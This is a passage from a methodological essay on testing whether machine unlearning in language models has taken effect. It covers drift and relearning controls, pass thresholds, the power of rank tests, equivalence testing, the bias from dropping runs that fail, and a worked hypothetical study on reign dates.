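Without this adjustment, gradient ascent scored near zero on both the forget set and the retain set. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, its extraction strength on the forget set was 0.77 before unlearning. After unlearning and the adjustment, it was 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.11 for NPO. The adjustment had removed most of gradient ascent's apparent forgetting along with the damage. The two models' retained ability matched only approximately, since the gradient ascent model kept 94% of its original retain-set score and the NPO model kept 87%. The ranking reversed when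 the model had to forget only 1% of the authors, with gradient ascent scoring 0.13 and NPO 0.25.

The procedure is useful for comparing methods, but it can't replace a sham update. Its baseline is the original model, so any drift on the target that remains after mixing still counts as forgetting. It also tests a mixture that may behave differently from the evaluated checkpoint. Wang and colleagues found that forgetting changed smoothly with $\alpha$, whereas Cheng and Amiri found that mixed models could behave like the original over much of the range. If they do, restoring the model's general ability could also restore most of the target, even if unlearning had taken effect in the evaluated checkpoint.

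### When drift passes for recovered knowledge

An evaluator can make the opposite mistake when training an unlearned model further to see whether the target knowledge comes back. The model's score may rise because the knowledge was still in the weights, or because the new training taught the model how to answer the questions.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues on TOFU shows the second possibility. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though training on some questions should not have helped with the rest, because the model predates TOFU and the questions concerned different people.

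They conclude that TOFU contains regularities that connect its retain set to its forget set. The shared style of the author profiles may be one of them. Part of the gain could also have come from practice with multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning another copy of Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations. Under either one, an evaluator checking whether a target has returned can't conclude from a higher score that the model ever learned about the authors.

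The necessary control is a reference model that never learned the target and gets the same further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which fine-tuning a retrained reference on harmless data should not bring the forgotten content back. If the reference improves too, the evaluator can subtract its gain. For example, if further training raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 30% to 55% and a retrained reference's from 30% to 50%, only 5 points of the unlearned model's 25-point gain are evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. The two models should start from similar scores, because a model near chance and one near its ceiling may gain different amounts from the same training.

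When no retrained reference exists, a model that has not yet been trained on the target data can show whether the further training itself helps a model answer the test questions, as Phi-1.5 did here. This check matters most when the new training resembles the test. School maths is very unlikely to have taught an unlearned model virology, but training on questions about one set of TOFU authors can evidently help a model answer questions about another.

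## Setting thresholds and handling runs that fail the check

After subtracting drift and damage, an experimenter still has to decide how large a change counts as engagement. The threshold has to be higher than the changes that occur without any deletion. Gulati and Wunder's targeted shift fraction is scaled so that 1 is the effect of retraining. On ArxivMIA, a threshold of 0.05 would have ruled out the random variation between refits (standard deviation 0.014), but the routine update, which deleted nothing, reached 0.13 and would have passed.

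Their own limits are stricter:

| Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Shift on the forget set | At least 0.50 |
| Shift on the retain set | Between −0.20 and 0.20 |
| Perplexity on retained text and on unseen text | At most 10% above the level before unlearning |
| Membership AUC | Between 0.45 and 0.55 |

A 10% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.095 nats in the loss. A run also fails if its training loss exceeds 20 on any batch or stops being a finite number.

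Theory doesn't determine these values, which Gulati and Wunder call engineering tolerances. The first limit is only a minimum, so a model that overshoots retraining fivefold would meet it. That model is more likely to fail the membership limit, because its forget set would score as less familiar than unseen text.

The right threshold also depends on the claim. If a model has moved halfway to the retrained reference, unlearning has clearly taken effect, but much of the forget-set knowledge may remain. Partial unlearning can be enough if the main outcome changes and damage to the model doesn't explain the change. A null result needs a higher threshold, because the remaining knowledge could explain why the outcome didn't change.

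Gulati and Wunder fixed their limits after exploratory work but before the confirmatory runs, and used the same limits for both datasets. Fixing them early matters because several thresholds are usually defensible. Suppose five runs lower the target score by 12, 14, 15, 22 and 25 points, and the main outcome changes only in the last two. With a threshold of 20 points, both runs that pass support the hypothesis, but with a threshold of 10, all five pass and only two support it. A researcher who has seen the main outcome can pick the threshold that gives the answer she prefers.

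### Every criterion on the same checkpoint

Gulati and Wunder require each checkpoint to meet all the limits by itself. An invented example shows why averages won't do. Suppose that three runs all stay within the retain-set limit and give these results:

| Run | Shift on the forget set | Rise in perplexity | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 16% | No |
| B | 0.30 | 1% | No |
| C | 0.55 | 6% | Yes |
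| Average | 0.60 | 8% | Yes |

Run A caused a lot of forgetting and damaged the model, while run B did little of either. Their average looks like a model that forgot a lot without damage, but neither run produced such a model.

This is how Gulati and Wunder's averages for one gradient-ascent setting could meet the limits for both forgetting and preserved ability when only one of the three checkpoints did. None of the three met the membership limit. The researchers had added this setting after seeing other results, while looking for a strength between those that changed the model too little and those that damaged it. Someone who reported only the averages could have claimed that the search had succeeded on forgetting and preserved ability.

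Under one scheme, a setting passes if every run passes, fails if every run fails, and is otherwise inconclusive. That works for three runs, but passing gets harder as the number of runs grows. If each run independently has an 80% chance of passing, all three pass 51% of the time, but all ten pass only 11%. With more runs, it is better to decide in advance what share has to pass.

### Whether the check can detect anything

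A check can also be too small to ever change its default verdict. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* gives an exact condition for this. Its screen takes $m$ facts that a model should have forgotten and $n$ facts that it was never taught, ranks them all by how much the loss on each has changed, and rejects the model if the first group ranks significantly lower.

If the model treats both kinds of fact alike, every arrangement of the ranks is equally likely. The most damning arrangement, with all the forget facts at the bottom, is one of $\binom{m+n}{m}$, so the p-value can never be smaller than $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. The researchers were testing up to $K=20$ unlearned models at a time and wanted a total error rate of $\alpha=0.05$. They used Holm's correction for multiple tests, under which the strongest result must have a p-value of at most $\alpha/K$. The screen can therefore reject a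 model only if

$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

Here the right-hand side is 400. With four facts of each kind, the left-hand side is 70, so the p-value can't fall below 0.014, but the correction requires 0.0025. This version of the screen excluded none of the 820 candidates and would have excluded none even if every model had recited the facts perfectly. With 16 untaught facts instead of four, the left-hand side is 4,845. That version excluded 498 of the 820 candidates, 238 of which had the lowest p-value the test can produce.

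Adding untaught facts would have been easier than adding forget facts, because it only meant scoring more sentences, while more forget facts would have changed what the models had to learn and unlearn. Eight untaught facts would have satisfied the condition, since $\binom{12}{4}=495$.

Satisfying the condition only makes a rejection possible, and the paper warns against confusing this with statistical power. With eight untaught facts, the strongest of 20 results is significant only if every forget fact ranks below every untaught one, so all 32 pairs must be in the expected order. With 16 untaught facts, it can still be significant with up to four of the 64 pairs in the wrong order.

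The same arithmetic applies to training runs. If an experimenter ranks three unlearned models against three sham-updated ones, there are 20 possible arrangements, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.05. If she tests two targets and corrects for multiple comparisons, she can't get a significant result at the 0.05 level, however large the effect.

An insensitive check can err in either direction. The nonce-fact screen passes a run unless there is evidence that the model still remembers, so an insensitive version passes every run. If a check instead requires a significant fall below the sham update, low sensitivity makes it fail every run.

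### Not shown to differ, or shown to be equivalent

Even the stronger screen could not reject 322 candidates. The test had not shown that these candidates retained the facts, but that doesn't establish that the facts had been removed.

To claim that two things are practically the same, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. She chooses a margin, the largest difference she is willing to ignore, and tests whether the difference falls within that margin in either direction. Suppose her margin is 5 points and an unlearned model scores 2 points below its sham-updated counterpart on some task, with an interval from 8 points below to 4 points above. She hasn't shown a difference, because the interval includes zero, but she hasn't shown equivalence either, because the interval extends beyond the 5-point margin.

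*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* applied this test to the 322 survivors with a margin of 0.93 nats. Only 28.0% (95% interval 22.6% to 34.0%) were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. The median survivor was 1.93 nats away from such a model, a factor of about seven in the probability of each token.

The researchers based the margin on how much the loss on a fact shifted when they rebuilt their retrained reference. This is a better basis than a round number, such as the 0.5 nats in their withdrawn certificate, but it makes the check easier to pass when training is noisier. When they reset all their limits this way, at least one candidate qualified in 15 of the 45 combinations of model and seed, mostly in the model family whose retraining varied most. In the other 30, the procedure returned "uncertified" instead of naming the least bad candidate.

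### Dropping runs that failed

Suppose an experimenter does ten unlearning runs and four fail the check. One reason to drop the four is that they can't show what depends on the target. Social scientists face the same question with *manipulation checks*, which test whether a treatment had its intended immediate effect on participants. *To be or not to be in the sample*, a study of the practice in accounting research, describes both positions. Some researchers recommend removing participants who fail, to gain statistical power, while others warn that this undermines the randomisation the experiment depends on.

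*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that dropping such subjects can cause serious bias. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) lists this among several common errors that come from selecting on or adjusting for something the treatment could have affected. Dropping unlearning runs that fail the engagement check could cause the same problem, because engagement is a result of the run, and runs that engaged may differ from the rest in other ways.

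For example, suppose a researcher unlearns a target in five small models and five large ones, and gives a sham update to another copy of each. The small models score 40% on the main test and the large ones 60%, whether or not they lose the target. Unlearning takes effect only in the small models. If she drops the five large models where it failed but keeps their sham-updated copies, the remaining unlearned models average 40% and the ten sham-updated models average 50%. The 10-point difference looks like an effect of unlearning, but it arises only because she dropped the large models from one group.

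She can fix this comparison more easily than a psychologist could, because the same model can receive both treatments. If she drops each failed model together with its sham-updated copy, she compares 40% with 40%, but the result applies only to small models. Pairing also doesn't remove bias that arises during the run. If the runs that engaged were also the ones that happened to damage the model most, keeping only those would exaggerate the effect of losing the target.

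Qian and colleagues show how much a single exclusion can change a result. They compared their unlearning method with others on four kinds of personal data, using a score that rewards forgetting and penalises damage. Across all four, their method scored 7.10 points below the best rival, almost entirely because of one kind, the city of birth. Without it, their method led by 0.01 points. Because they noticed this after seeing the results, they kept the four-part comparison as their main one and reported the three-part comparison as a sensitivity analysis. When they repeated the three-part comparison with new random seeds, the rival led by 0.86 points.

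An experimenter can safely exclude questions that the original model couldn't answer, because she measured that before unlearning and the procedure can't have affected it. She can also exclude a run that a power cut ended. Qian and colleagues exclude missing runs without estimating their results, and don't count engineering failures as negative results. A run whose loss explodes is different because the procedure caused the failure, and Gulati and Wunder count it as a fail.

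### What to report instead

The safest main analysis includes every run. It estimates what happens when someone applies this procedure, and Aronow and colleagues likewise argue for analyzing the data without dropping any participants. The drawback is that runs where unlearning failed dilute the measured effect. If losing the target lowers the main score by 20 points but only six of ten runs lose it, the average fall is 12 points.

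A second analysis can plot the main outcome against how much of the target each run removed. If runs that removed more also changed the outcome more, that is some evidence that the outcome depends on the target. Stronger unlearning usually does more damage to the model too, so it helps to choose several strengths in advance, do several runs at each, and include the score on unrelated questions in the same graph.

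The experimenter can also divide the average effect by the share of runs that engaged:

$$\text{effect of engagement}=\frac{\text{average fall in the main score, over all runs}}{\text{share of runs that engaged}}=\frac{12}{0.6}=20\text{ points}.$$

Economists and medical statisticians use this calculation when some people don't take the treatment they were assigned. If some sham updates also pass the check, their share has to be subtracted from the denominator. The calculation assumes that unlearning affects the main outcome only by changing the target. If every run also loses 5 points through general damage, whether or not it engaged, the average fall is 17 points and the division gives 28 instead of 20.

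Using the share of the target removed instead of the share of runs requires the further assumption that the effect is proportional to the share removed. This assumption fails if a model can do a task almost as well with half of the relevant facts as with all of them.

Dividing by the share of runs that engaged adds no evidence, because it increases the standard error by the same factor as the estimate. If the standard error of the 12-point fall is 3 points, the standard error of the 20-point estimate is 5. If only one run in ten had engaged, the standard error would be 30, and if none had, the formula would divide by zero.

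### A failed check that stayed in the analysis

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), which tested a prompt rather than unlearning, kept every run after a check had failed in all conditions. In each simulation, a language model played ten characters in a residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. In half of the 80 runs, all ten characters also received an instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. The check required this instruction to increase protective language by a factor of more than 1.2.

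GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B had passed the check in a pilot with three runs per condition, and Fukui had replaced another model that failed it. In the main experiment, the factors were 1.00 in English and 0.74 in Japanese for GPT-4o-mini, and 1.17 and 0.99 for Qwen. A limit of 1.15, chosen after seeing these results, would have turned one of the four failures into a pass. The pilot had so few runs that a model could easily have passed it by luck.

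The main outcome was an index of "collective pathology", which rises with sexual content and private monologue and falls with protective language. In an earlier study with Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction lowered the index in English and raised it in Japanese. In the new runs, the instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's index in English by 1.2 standard deviations. It therefore probably did affect GPT-4o-mini in English, and the check failed because it tested for the wrong change.

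In Japanese, neither model's index changed clearly, and Fukui concludes that the harmful effect in Japanese is specific to Llama. This conclusion rests on null results from two conditions in which the check showed no sign that the instruction had worked. Fukui concedes it "cannot be fully excluded" that the instruction had no influence on these models. Fukui was right to keep the runs, but we can't use the Japanese results to judge how these models respond to the instruction.

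Fukui also presents the failed check as a finding that these models comply with the instruction in other ways. That may be true, but if a failed check is interpreted this way, no result could have shown that the instruction didn't work. The check also overlapped with the main outcome, because protective language counts towards both. An instruction that increased protective language would both pass the check and improve the index.

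### Whether the check disturbs the experiment

Fukui's check was at least unobtrusive, because it only counted words in the recorded conversations. Psychologists object to some manipulation checks because asking people about a treatment can change what they do next. A participant who has to rate how angry an insult made her may calm down or realise what the experiment is about.

Measuring earlier doesn't necessarily help. In *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse whether to measure background characteristics, such as political attitudes, before or after the treatment. Asking beforehand can change how people react to the treatment, while answers given afterwards may already reflect it. They cite research in which some effects of asking beforehand lasted for weeks.

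A language model with frozen weights keeps nothing from a separate conversation, so the objection doesn't apply to a check run in one. It does apply if the check and the main test share a context. For example, a question that mentions Dijkstra's algorithm could prompt the model to use a method it would not otherwise have used. An agent that saves notes between conversations could carry over the same hint. The objection is strongest for checks that train the model further to see whether knowledge returns, because they change the weights, so those checks should run on a copy of the model.

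### One study from plan to verdict

In a hypothetical study, a researcher wants to know whether a language model estimates when medieval charters were written by remembering the reign dates of the kings they name. She hypothesizes that removing those dates from the model would lower its accuracy by more than 5 points, and she considers any smaller effect unimportant.

She plans ten unlearning runs, each paired with a sham update that uses the same seed and retain data. All 20 models will answer 200 four-option questions about reign dates, 400 questions about unrelated history, and the main test of 300 charters. Each question and each charter gets its own conversation. In a pilot, sham-updated models answered 75% of the reign-date questions correctly, which is 50 points above chance. She decides that a run has engaged if its reign-date score is at least 25 points below its partner's and its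 unrelated-history score is no more than 5 points below, both on the same checkpoint. Before starting, she writes down how she will reach a verdict, using all ten pairs whether or not they pass:

| Runs that pass the check | 95% interval for the fall in charter accuracy | Verdict on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more of 10 | Entirely above 5 points | Supported |
| 8 or more of 10 | Entirely below 5 points | Not supported |
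| 8 or more of 10 | Includes 5 points | Uninterpretable, because the estimate is too imprecise |
| 7 or fewer of 10 | Anything | Uninterpretable, because too few runs engaged |

In her first attempt, charter accuracy falls by 1.0 point, with an interval from a 1.1-point rise to a 3.1-point fall. The reign-date score falls by only 4 points on average and no run passes the check, so the verdict is "uninterpretable", even though the charter result would look like a clear answer on its own.

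The same settings did erase a set of planted facts, so she looks for a problem with the target. She finds that her training texts mostly give the length of each reign, while the questions ask for years. She rewrites the texts and writes new check questions, but keeps the same thresholds. She treats the next ten pairs as a second study and will report both.

This time, nine of the ten runs pass. The reign-date score falls from 75% to 35% on average, and the unrelated-history score falls by 2 points. Charter accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The differences between partners have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from a 0.6-point rise to a 3.6-point fall. The whole interval is below a 5-point fall, so the verdict is "not supported". The two studies have almost the same charter results, but only in the second had the models lost most of the dates.

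The runs removed 40 of the 50 points above chance, or 80% of what the questions could detect. Dividing by 0.8 gives an estimated fall of 1.9 points for complete removal, with an upper limit of 4.6, so the verdict would not change. This assumes proportionality, which is doubtful here. The dates that survived may belong to the most famous kings, who probably appear in many of the charters. To find out, she can separately score the charters that name those kings.
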